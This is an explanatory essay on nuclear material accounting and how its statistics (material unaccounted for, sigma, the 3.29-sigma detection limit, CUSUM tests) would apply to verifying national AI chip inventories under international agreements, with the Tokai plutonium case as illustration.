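# Accounting uncertainty in national AI chip inventories and the smallest detectable diversion

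## Nuclear material accounting and its counterpart for AI chips

Nuclear material accounting is the bookkeeping that plant operators, governments and international inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium. Operators record what they hold, what arrives and what leaves, and periodically measure what is there. Any gap between the records and the measurement needs an explanation, because plutonium missing from a civilian plant could end up in a bomb. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would set up a similar check on the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. A country that joined would declare its chips, and a verifier would then need to know how many could be missing without the accounts showing it.

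Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already reviewed how states verify non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests, and applied the lessons to AI chips in detail. Baker found that, except under the test bans, verification consists largely of inspectors checking each state's account of what it has and where. Even a false account is useful, because it commits the state to many specific figures, and a visit to a single site can contradict them. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that states had already managed with nuclear treaties, if they first developed affordable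 ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited verification system that could expand quickly.

### The balance for a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants around the world, and its *Safeguards Glossary* fixes the vocabulary. There the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. Inspectors calculate it for a defined area, such as a plant or one section of a plant, over the period between two physical stocktakings:

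MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The book inventory is the opening stock plus additions minus removals, which is the amount that should be present. The operator then measures the closing stock, called the physical inventory, and this becomes the opening stock of the next period.

A hypothetical plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives fuel containing 400 kg, ships out 390 kg, and measures 127 kg at the end of the year. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 120 + 400 − 390 − 127 = 3 kg. A positive MUF means an apparent loss, and a negative one an apparent gain.

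Honest plants of this kind almost never report a MUF of exactly zero, because nobody can count plutonium in a tank of acid. Operators measure the volume, draw a sample and analyse it in a laboratory, and every step introduces error. Instruments drift out of calibration, a small sample may not represent the whole tank, and some material stays behind in the equipment. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its balance, expressed as a relative standard deviation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. These values go back to operating experience from the 1970s, and the agency regards them as achievable in normal operation. For the 400 kg passing through the invented plant, 1% is 4 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable. Inspectors formally test MUF against sigma, the standard deviation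 that measurement error alone would produce.

Whether 4 kg is a small error depends on how much plutonium a bomb requires. The agency uses a threshold called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Both values allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses. For low enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

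A significant quantity is a fixed amount, but at a given percentage error, the error in kilograms grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At a plant that handles 80 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 0.8 kg, or a tenth of a significant quantity. At one that handles 800 kg, equally careful work leaves an error of 8 kg, a whole significant quantity.

### What a zero can hide

A MUF of zero does not prove that the operator is honest, just as a MUF of 3 kg does not prove theft. The table uses the same invented plant, which should have 130 kg in stock at the end of the year, and varies what the operator does. All amounts are in kilograms.

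| What happened | Opening | Additions | Removals | Closing | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing taken; the closing measurement reads 3 kg too low | 120 | 400 | 390 | 127 | 3 |
| 3 kg taken; the operator falsifies nothing | 120 | 400 | 390 | 127 | 3 |
| 3 kg taken; the closing measurement reads 3 kg too high | 120 | 400 | 390 | 130 | 0 |
| 3 kg taken; the operator books it as waste | 120 | 400 | 393 | 127 | 0 |
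| 3 kg taken; the operator lists it as still in store | 120 | 400 | 390 | 130 | 0 |

An operator who takes 3 kg and falsifies nothing ends up with the same accounts as an honest operator whose measurements happen to be off by 3 kg. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter lets the loss appear in the balance and hopes the plant's measurement error is large enough to explain it.

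Booking the stolen plutonium as waste, by contrast, brings the balance back to zero. Discards, transfers to waste and nuclear losses all lower the book inventory, so an operator can use them to set MUF to any convenient value if nobody verifies them. The agency calls such entries "MUF tuners". Listing the stolen plutonium as still in store also gives a balance of zero. Checking the arithmetic can't reveal this false entry, so an inspector has to measure the containers and compare the result with the operator's figure.

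A high reading may produce a MUF of zero by luck, but an operator who knew that an instrument read high could also arrange it. The agency therefore calculates MUF from its own measurements as well as the operator's, and tracks the figures over several years. A long run of perfect zeros at such a plant would itself be suspicious, because measurement error should scatter the results.

### Items and bulk

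All of this concerns bulk accounting, which measures loose material by weighing, sampling and analysis. Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants use this method. At most reactors, the uranium is inside fuel assemblies that arrive, stay and leave as whole objects. There the IAEA relies on item accounting, in which inspectors count the objects, check their identities and confirm that nobody has opened them.

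In an item area, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other value indicates a problem that needs investigating, often a mistake in the books. If the books list 200 fuel assemblies and the inspector finds 199, a calibration error cannot explain the missing one. The IAEA does not run its statistical evaluation of MUF in these areas.

Item accounting also has a weakness, because a count does not verify the identity of each item. An operator might replace a real fuel assembly with a dummy, or borrow fuel from another site during an inspection, and a count alone would miss both. Serial numbers and seals make these tricks harder, and Baker notes that inspectors have used serial numbers for both fuel assemblies and missiles.

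### The balance for a country's chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the enormous volumes of arithmetic that AI systems need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples, and adds that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all such chips. The balance for a country has the same form as the one for a plant:

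Inventory difference = opening stock + production + imports − exports − failures − scrap − closing count

The inventory difference is the chip equivalent of MUF, and a positive value means that chips are missing. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 accelerators. During the year it makes 50,000, imports 400,000, exports 30,000, loses 12,000 to failure and scraps 8,000. The book inventory is then 1,400,000. If inspectors find 1,395,000, the inventory difference is 5,000 chips, or about 0.4% of the stock.

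The production term is zero for most countries, so imports are the main addition to their inventories. Movements between data centres inside the country cancel out of the national total, although the count can still miss a chip in transit on the day. Failures and scrap can easily overlap, so a chip that fails in March and is shredded in October must leave the books only once. A failed chip in storage still physically exists, so it must either stay on the books until it is destroyed or be left out of both the books and the closing count.

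Operators can also use false reports of failures and scrap to keep missing chips out of a chip account's material unaccounted for (MUF). A data centre that sends 5,000 working chips to a secret site can report them as burnt out, and the national balance will still close exactly. Much as in nuclear accounting, an inspector would have to see the failed chips, or watch their destruction, before accepting the entry.

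A count of missing chips does not measure the computing capacity lost, because AI chips differ greatly in performance. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and in practice chips can fall well short of them or rank differently.

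A total in H100-equivalents (H100e) doesn't show which chips are missing. A shortfall of 100,000 H100e could be 100,000 H100s or about 43,000 TPUv7s, and inspectors would look for those in different places. A simple count of chips would not reveal that someone had replaced new chips with the same number of old ones. Enriched uranium poses a similar problem, and the IAEA requires two figures for it, the total weight of uranium and the weight of the fissile isotopes within it. A chip account would likewise need to record the number of chips of each model, with H100e calculated from those numbers.

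Chips have no agreed significant quantity. The closest equivalent is Koopmanschap and Barten's compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation of the agreement becomes possible, but they don't specify its level. They also warn that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may decrease over time, which would make a chip threshold less stable than the 8 kg set for plutonium. If the threshold fell, an account that had been accurate enough might no longer be, even if the quality of its records stayed the same.

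### Countable objects, estimated totals

The main difference between the two kinds of account is that chips are easier to quantify. An accelerator remains one solid object from packaging to shredding, so inspectors can count accelerators without weighing or dissolving them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose that inspectors in a data centre read the chips' unique identifiers and count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy.

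With a complete chip register of this kind, a country would resemble a very large item facility. Its inventory difference should be zero, and if 5,000 chips were missing, the register would provide their serial numbers for tracing. Clerical mistakes and forged labels would still be possible, but there would be almost no measurement error.

Unlike nuclear material accounts, public estimates of national chip stocks are inferred from financial data, because chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue, estimates how it divides among chip models, and uses reported or estimated prices to convert it into a number of chips. Errors in the assumed price carry over into the chip count. Suppose revenue is $30 billion and the assumed average price is $30,000 a chip, which implies one million chips. If the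 true average price was $33,000, buyers received only about 909,000 chips, and the estimate includes about 91,000 that never existed but are indistinguishable on paper from missing chips.

Dividing the world total among countries requires further inference. Epoch AI's import database (listed in its *AI chips*) uses customs records and domestic production figures. It estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China has about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

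National chip totals therefore behave like bulk estimates, even though chips can be counted individually, as fuel assemblies can, and they are imprecise by nuclear standards. The standard deviation for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, which corresponds to a 90% interval of about ±1.6%. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chips run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The comparison is a little unfair because plant operators have access to their own tanks, while Epoch AI has no access to the warehouses where chips are held. Still, a verifier with only public figures would start with Epoch AI's level of uncertainty.

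The public figures also lack a physical inventory to compare with cumulative sales, which are a kind of book inventory, because no one has carried out a national count. If an analyst instead assumed that every delivered chip is still where its buyer put it, the inventory difference would be zero by construction and would provide no information about diversion.

### Diversion and omission

The discussion so far has covered only missing material that had been declared. For states under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. It treats undeclared material separately, as material that a state should have placed under safeguards but did not. For chips, diversion means moving declared chips to an undeclared place or use. Chips that a country leaves out of its opening declaration count as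 omitted, not diverted.

The two violations affect the accounts differently. Suppose the country in the example had 1,100,000 chips at the start but declared 1,000,000. The 100,000 omitted chips appear in neither the opening stock nor the closing count, so they will never appear in the inventory difference, even if the country reports every later import, export and failure honestly and every inspection matches the books. Better counting at the declared sites would not reveal them.

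In principle, a verifier could detect chips missing from a country's declaration by starting the account before large stocks of modern AI chips existed. These stocks are only a few years old, so the verifier could begin with an opening stock close to zero and add up everything the country has since made or bought. The missing chips would then appear as an inventory difference. However, the account would include every error in years of production, sales and customs records, most of which were kept for other purposes. It would also miss chips that entered the country without a record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose title uses "diversion" in the export-control sense of goods leaving a lawful trade route, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. A government could more easily omit smuggled chips from its declaration, since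 no import record would contradict it.

Ownership data give some idea of how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were attributable to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified individually held only 15% of the chips, though its search covered only large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when a country joined. That seems right, but the agreement would then depend heavily on the country's opening declaration, since an undetected omission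 would matter for as long as the hidden chips remained useful.

The early nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker records that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones; Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to wider rights of access. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and inspectors can find microscopic particles of undeclared material by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips leave no such residue when they are moved, but hidden chips in use need electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at a facility of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

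## How record errors set the smallest detectable diversion

Inspectors who find 5,000 fewer chips than the books list need to know how much an honest country's books would usually differ from its count. Sigma measures this: it is the standard deviation of the inventory difference that record and counting errors alone would produce. A gap of 5,000 is ordinary if sigma is 10,000 chips, but an honest country would almost never show a gap that size if sigma is 500. Sigma also determines how many chips a country could remove before the verifier would probably notice.

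### The alarm and the limit

An honest country's inventory difference is the sum of many small errors, some upward and some downward. Sums of this kind tend towards a normal distribution, here centred on zero. The verifier chooses a threshold and investigates whenever the difference exceeds it. Bad luck will sometimes push an honest country over the threshold, and the probability of this is the false alarm rate, α. To hold the rate at α, the verifier sets

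alarm threshold = z(1−α) × sigma

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For a 5% false alarm rate, z(0.95) is 1.645. The test is one-sided, since only missing chips suggest diversion.

Now suppose the country removes M chips and leaves the books alone. The errors behave as before, but the whole distribution moves up by M, so the alarm sounds with probability

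detection probability = Φ(M / sigma − z(1−α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A diversion exactly as large as the threshold has only a 50% chance of detection, because half the time the errors run in the country's favour and hide part of the loss. To catch a diversion with probability 1−β, where β is the chance of missing it, M has to exceed the threshold by a further z(1−β) sigma:

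smallest detectable diversion = [z(1−α) + z(1−β)] × sigma

With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the smallest detectable diversion is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 sigma, where sigma is the standard deviation of the accounting error. If sigma is 1,000 chips, a discrepancy above 1,645 chips triggers an alarm, and the smallest detectable diversion is 3,290 chips. A country that diverts fewer chips still risks an alarm, with a 64% chance at 2,000 chips and a 26% chance at 1,000.

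Other choices of α and β change the multiple of sigma as follows.

| False alarm rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.56 | 2.93 | 3.61 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.93 | 3.29 | 3.97 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.61 | 3.97 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.37 | 4.74 | 5.42 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the multiple of sigma, and therefore the detection limit, by only about a fifth, whereas differences in record quality can change sigma itself a hundredfold.

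The 5% and 95% come from nuclear practice. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that the IAEA's standing group of outside advisers recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5%. Some critics thought this let too many diversions through, but with sigma fixed, a verifier can raise the detection probability only by accepting more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. Lyman had earlier been more willing to accept them. His 2005 paper, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argued that the public had come to accept false alarms at airports after the September 2001 attacks and would accept them in nuclear safeguards too. In a chip agreement with monthly accounts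 and 20 honest members, a 5% rate would produce about one false accusation a month. A 1% rate seems more tolerable and reduces sensitivity only slightly.

### Reading the limit off an interval

Analysts who estimate chip stocks usually publish a 90% interval but not sigma. If the errors are normal, the interval extends 1.645 sigma on either side of the central estimate, so its full width is 3.29 sigma. This is also the smallest diversion that can be detected with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate.

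Suppose analysts estimate that a country has acquired 1,000,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 900,000 to 1,100,000. The smallest detectable diversion is then 200,000 chips, the full width of the interval, because the country may have acquired 1,100,000. In that case, it could hide almost 200,000 and still show inspectors more than 900,000, which is within the interval. A diversion of 100,000 would reduce the stock to 900,000 only if the country had acquired exactly 1,000,000.

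This rule assumes an exact physical count. In the example, the book sigma is about 60,800 chips. If the count has an independent sigma of 30,000, the combined sigma is about 67,800, and the limit rises to 223,000. The rule also assumes that the true value falls outside the published interval one time in ten. If analysts were overconfident and the real errors were twice as large as the interval implies, the limit would double to 400,000, and an alarm set at the bottom of the published interval would sound for an honest country 21% of the time instead of 5%.

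The last assumption is that the errors are roughly normal. Estimates built by multiplying uncertain factors tend to have a longer tail above the centre than below it. Take a log-normal estimate, one whose logarithm is normal, with a median of 1,000,000 chips and a 90% interval from 667,000 to 1,500,000. At 5% false alarms and 95% detection, the interval's width still gives the smallest detectable diversion if the verifier sets the alarm at the bottom of the interval, because a country with 1,500,000 chips must divert 833,000 to fall below 667,000. The formula with sigma, however, gives the wrong threshold. This distribution has a standard deviation of about 258,000, so a threshold 1.645 sigma below the median would raise the alarm only if inspectors found fewer than 576,000 chips. An honest country would trigger it about 1.3% of the time, and a diversion would have to reach 924,000 chips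 for a 95% chance of detection.

Skew also changes the limit at other detection probabilities. In this example, a loss of 333,000 chips has an even chance of being detected, compared with 417,000 for a normal distribution with an interval of the same width. A diverter would exploit the long upper tail. A country that really had 1,500,000 chips could hide 500,000, and the count would match the central estimate exactly.

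### Independent errors and shared errors

Sigma depends more on whether the record errors have a common cause than on how many there are. Consider a country with 2,000,000 chips and one record for each. Clerks get 1% of the records wrong, and each wrong record adds or drops one chip with equal probability. Most of these 20,000 errors cancel. Each record contributes a variance of 0.01, so the total variance is 20,000 and sigma is its square root, about 141 chips. The smallest detectable diversion is about 465 chips, or 0.02% of the stock.

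Now suppose the clerks make no mistakes, but the count of all 2,000,000 chips depends on one conversion factor, such as an assumed average price, with a standard deviation of 2%. An error in that factor shifts the whole count in one direction, so nothing cancels. Sigma is 40,000 chips and the smallest detectable diversion is about 132,000, roughly 280 times the figure for the clerks' errors.

The variances of the two kinds of error add, giving a combined sigma of 40,000.25 chips. Correcting every clerical mistake would lower the detection limit by less than one chip. More records would not help either. If the stock grew to 8,000,000 chips, the shared sigma would quadruple to 160,000, while the clerical sigma would only double to 283, because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of records. As a share of the stock, the clerical error shrinks while the shared error stays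 at 2%, so systematic error dominates any large account.

Clerical errors can also be systematic. If all 20,000 wrong records were duplicate entries, the books would list about 20,000 chips that do not exist, with a standard deviation of only 141. A verifier could subtract this excess if the duplication rate were known, but would otherwise find about 20,000 chips apparently missing. Recounting the chips would not resolve the discrepancy because the error is in the books. The verifier would need an independent source, such as the manufacturer's list of serial numbers.

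### Combining the terms of the balance

A national balance has seven terms, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, including those of the subtracted terms. The table shows an invented standard deviation for each term, using the invented country from the previous section.

| Term | Chips | Standard deviation | Variance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100.00 |
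| Production | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Imports | 400,000 | 12,000 | 144.00 |
| Exports | 30,000 | 900 | 0.81 |
| Failures | 12,000 | 1,200 | 1.44 |
| Scrap | 8,000 | 800 | 0.64 |
| Closing count | 1,395,000 | 2,000 | 4.00 |

The variances sum to 251.89 million, so sigma is about 15,900 chips and the limit is about 52,200. Opening stock and imports account for nearly all of the variance. Perfect records of exports, failures and scrap would reduce sigma by fewer than 100 chips, even though the failure and scrap records have the largest relative errors. Halving the error in imports would lower the limit to about 39,500.

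Correlation changes the total. When two terms enter the balance with the same sign, their combined variance is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If analysts derived both the opening stock and the imports from the same price assumption, ρ would be close to 1, and the two errors would add directly to 22,000 chips. Sigma would rise to about 22,200 and the limit to about 73,000, with no change in the quality of any single figure.

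When the terms have opposite signs, the last part of the expression becomes negative, and a shared error partly cancels. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a program that simulates plant accounts, derives this for nuclear material. It treats each measured value as the true value multiplied by 1 + R + S, where R is the random error and S is the systematic error. A flow of size I then adds I²(δ_R² + δ_S²) to the variance, where δ_R and δ_S are the relative standard deviations of the two errors. The opening stock C₀ and closing stock C₁ add similar terms. But if the operator measures both stocks with the same instrument without recalibrating it in between, the two measurements share S, and the total variance falls by 2C₀C₁δ_S².

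The reduction can be large. For a plant with 120 kg of plutonium at the start of the year and 127 kg at the end, a 1% systematic error would contribute 1.75 kg to the uncertainty in the balance if the two stocktakings were independent, but only 0.07 kg (1% of the 7 kg change) if they used the same instrument. Both stock figures may still be 1% wrong. Similarly, a chip count that misses the same storeroom every year does not affect the annual balance.

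### A country and its sites

Suppose the 2,000,000 chips are spread over 100 data centres, each with 20,000 chips and a sigma of 100. The limit at each site is 329 chips, and the site limits add up to 32,900. If the errors are independent, however, the national sigma is 100 × √100 = 1,000 chips and the national limit is 3,290, a tenth of that sum. The national limit would reach 32,900 only if a single fault caused all the errors, such as a defect in scanning software that every site used. Misrecorded transfers between sites add to the site errors but cancel out of the national total.

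Whether the site or national account is more useful depends on how the country diverts chips. Taking 1,000 chips from one data centre moves that site's difference by ten sigma, which a site test would almost certainly detect. The national difference moves by only one sigma, which gives a 26% chance of an alarm. If the country instead takes 50 chips from each of the 100 sites, it diverts 5,000 in total. That moves the national difference by five sigma, which the national test would almost certainly detect, but each site's difference by only half a sigma.

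Separate site tests also produce more false alarms. With 100 tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one honest site triggers an alarm is over 99%. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the verifier has to raise the threshold at each site from 1.645 to about 3.28 sigma, which raises the smallest detectable diversion at a site from 329 to 493 chips. Against the country that took 50 chips from every site, the stricter tests together have about a 24% chance of raising an alarm, so a verifier would want a combined account as well as separate site accounts.

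### Slow diversion

A country can also spread a diversion over time. Suppose each monthly account has a sigma of 1,000 chips, errors are independent from month to month, and the country diverts 500 chips a month. Each month's test then has a 13% chance of raising an alarm. If the verifier adds the monthly differences together, the loss grows in proportion to the number of months, n, while the random error grows only with √n. After 44 months, the cumulative loss is 22,000 chips and has reached 3.29 times the standard deviation of the summed error.

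Successive nuclear material balances are correlated because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. Overcounting the stock at the end of December makes December's loss look too small and January's too large by the same amount, so the error cancels when the two losses are added. In *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, Burr and Hamada therefore treat the variances of successive balances and the covariances between them as key to the probability of detecting a loss.

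More frequent accounts do not necessarily make a slow diversion easier to detect. According to a result by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, summarised by Sandia National Laboratories, the most powerful test for a gradual loss of unknown pattern over a fixed period, at a fixed false alarm rate, uses only the total difference for the whole period. If the aim is to detect a loss within three months, monthly balances add nothing to the best achievable detection probability, and testing them separately can lower it. The same holds for dividing a plant into smaller areas. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that systematic errors do not change the conclusion. Frequent balances still help to detect an abrupt loss sooner and to narrow down when and where it happened.

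Since nobody knows in advance when a diversion will start, inspectors can use sequential tests, which update a running score as each balance arrives. The best known is the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, also called Page's test:

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + D(t)/sigma − k]

Here D(t) is the inventory difference in period t, k is an allowance for ordinary error, and the alarm sounds when the score S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an honest country's score tends to fall back to zero, and monthly accounts produce a false alarm about once every 28 years on average. Diverting one sigma a month raises the score by about 0.5 a month and sets off the alarm after roughly eight months. Diversion of less than half a sigma a month stays below the allowance and may go unnoticed for years.

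Inspectors can lower k to catch slower losses, but they will then detect abrupt losses somewhat more slowly. No single test is the most sensitive to every pattern of diversion (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*). A joint CUSUM addresses this by combining tests with different settings. Burr and Hamada (2014) applied one to sequences of plant balances.

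None of these tests can separate a steady diversion from a constant bias. If an error recurs in the same direction every month, its contribution to the cumulative difference grows with n, exactly as a steady diversion does. With a random sigma of σ_r and a shared sigma of σ_s per month, the smallest detectable diversion per month is

3.29 × √(σ_r²/n + σ_s²)

Only the first term shrinks over time. The table uses a random sigma of 1,000 chips, and the last two columns also include a shared sigma of 300 chips.

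| Months | Limit per month, random error only | Limit per month, with shared error | Total, with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,290 | 3,435 | 3,435 |
| 12 | 950 | 1,370 | 16,400 |
| 48 | 475 | 1,095 | 52,600 |

Because of the shared error, the smallest monthly diversion the verifier can detect cannot fall below 987 chips, however long the verifier waits, so the total that could disappear undetected keeps rising. With random error alone, that minimum would keep falling towards zero.

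Nuclear inspectors try to remove the bias by collecting a baseline series of balances while they are confident that nobody is diverting anything, then judging later balances against it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this reduces the effective sigma, but also that an operator could spoil the baseline by adding and removing material at random while the inspectors were collecting it. A diversion already under way during the baseline period would be treated as normal. The IAEA planned to compare suspiciously wide baselines with those of similar plants abroad, but very few such plants existed, and most had unique designs.

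### Why noisy records help a diverter

The smallest detectable diversion is proportional to sigma, so a country with poor records can divert more chips at the same risk of detection. Suppose it removes 10,000 chips. An alarm is nearly certain if sigma is 2,000, but the chance falls to 26% if sigma is 10,000. Even if the alarm sounds, the country can blame its poor records.

Poor records may leave the inspector unable to estimate sigma. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that data on measurement errors at reprocessing plants were often missing or unreliable, so inspectors had little basis for challenging an operator's figures.

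A verifier can limit this advantage by setting sigma from the accuracy a competent record-keeper should achieve and treating anything worse as a fault in itself. The IAEA's published accuracy values could serve as that standard if the agency keeps them up to date, which it has not always done. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) that in the mid-1980s the agency chose not to tighten its accuracy goal for reprocessing plants, on the grounds that a tighter goal would penalise operators for measuring well.

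### Miller's calculation for a large plant

The best-known application of the 3.29-sigma formula dates from 1990. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know whether IAEA inspectors could detect the loss of a single significant quantity, 8 kg of plutonium, from a large reprocessing plant. His example, as Lyman reports it, was the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The formula is

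E = 3.29 × δ × A

where E is the smallest loss that accounting should reveal, δ the relative measurement error and A the plutonium passing through the plant between stocktakings. With an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, Miller obtained 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

The arithmetic behind the 246 kg limit is sound. The limit implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year, or 0.93% of the fuel by weight, and a sigma of about 75 kg. Lovett, using a round throughput of 8,000 kg, put the agency's accuracy goal for a plant of this size at 250 kg. The alarm would sound at a measured shortfall of about 123 kg, half the limit, and a true loss of 246 kg would trigger it 95% of the time. Lyman misdescribes 246 kg as the amount a diversion must exceed before inspectors could be 95% certain that it had happened. For a loss of 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 6%,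 compared with 5% for a plant that has lost nothing.

The IAEA had long known that it could not meet the 8 kg goal at large plants. It accepted a looser standard, since phased out, of 8 kg or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3% is 3.29 times an error of 1%. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency had lowered its standard to what its methods could already achieve.

Lovett agreed that safeguards on reprocessing were inadequate at the time but thought them fixable. He considered 0.3% a reasonable guess at the error operators could achieve with a yearly balance, which would lower the limit to about 75 kg. He expected the rest of the improvement to come from near-real-time accounting, in which operators estimate the plutonium inside the plant every few days from the volume and concentration of the liquid in its buffer tanks. He cited an estimate that this could reveal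 losses of 18 kg over a week or 24 kg over a year, even with an error of 1%. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley, in *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, also judged that conventional accounting might meet the IAEA's projected goals if combined with near-real-time accounting.

A yearly limit of 24 kg seems to conflict with Avenhaus and Jaech's result that frequent balances do not improve the detection of gradual losses. The most likely explanation is that Lovett's preferred tests judge each balance against the plant's own past balances, which removes much of the systematic error that makes up Miller's 1%. If so, the improvement depends on the plant having reported its past balances honestly and on the bias staying constant. Lyman was sceptical because a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances must rely on less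 accurate measurements of material still in process.

Nuclear Engineering International describes accounting as the IAEA's basic safeguards measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements. Inspectors seal tanks and containers and point cameras at the places where fuel and plutonium move. Stolen plutonium has to leave the plant by some physical route, so a camera or a broken seal may reveal a theft far too small to show in the material balance.

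Cameras and seals raise the overall chance of detection but don't change sigma. If the accounts have a 6% chance of revealing an 8 kg loss and the cameras and seals have an independent 80% chance, the combined chance is about 81%. Nearly all of the assurance then comes from the cameras and seals, so it depends on how much of the plant they cover. Kuperman and colleagues note that inspectors cannot watch or seal many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks, and conclude that containment and surveillance cannot replace better accounting.

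## What nuclear accounts left unexplained

Miller calculated the 246 kg figure for a plant that Japan had not yet built. Operators of working plants have reported actual gaps of tens or hundreds of kilograms. In the best-documented cases, they eventually found most of the plutonium, or a plausible reason why it had never been there, but this often took years.

### Glove boxes at Tokai

A plant at Tokai, Japan, mixes plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. Technicians handle the plutonium in glove boxes, sealed chambers with built-in gloves. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, engineers and IAEA inspectors noticed plutonium building up inside the boxes soon after the plant opened in October 1988. The designers had allowed for about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 boxes, or 25 kg altogether. An inspection in 1990 found about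 20 kg. By May 1994 the total was close to 70 kg, more than half of it in three boxes.

Kuperman and colleagues give the material unaccounted for (MUF) in 1994 as 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The operator, the state corporation PNC, had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on an instrument that could measure the plutonium without dismantling the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was still about 15%, or about 10 kg. Even if all the plutonium was in the boxes, inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted, and the dispute stayed out of public view until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, disclosed it in May 1994.

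PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out and replaced the old boxes at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg. The gap was still more than one significant quantity, and the announcement came eight years after the plant opened. The IAEA's goal is to detect an abrupt diversion of this kind of plutonium within a month.

Hardly anyone believed that Japan had taken the plutonium. Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, doubted that it had left the plant. He worried more that other countries might suspect a diversion if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium was.

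Tokai also held between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in impure scrap, which was even harder to measure. The available instrument had an average error of 10% at best, which gives a sigma of 15 kg for 150 kg of plutonium. The detection formula puts the limit at about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced that PNC would spend five years making the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could analyse it.

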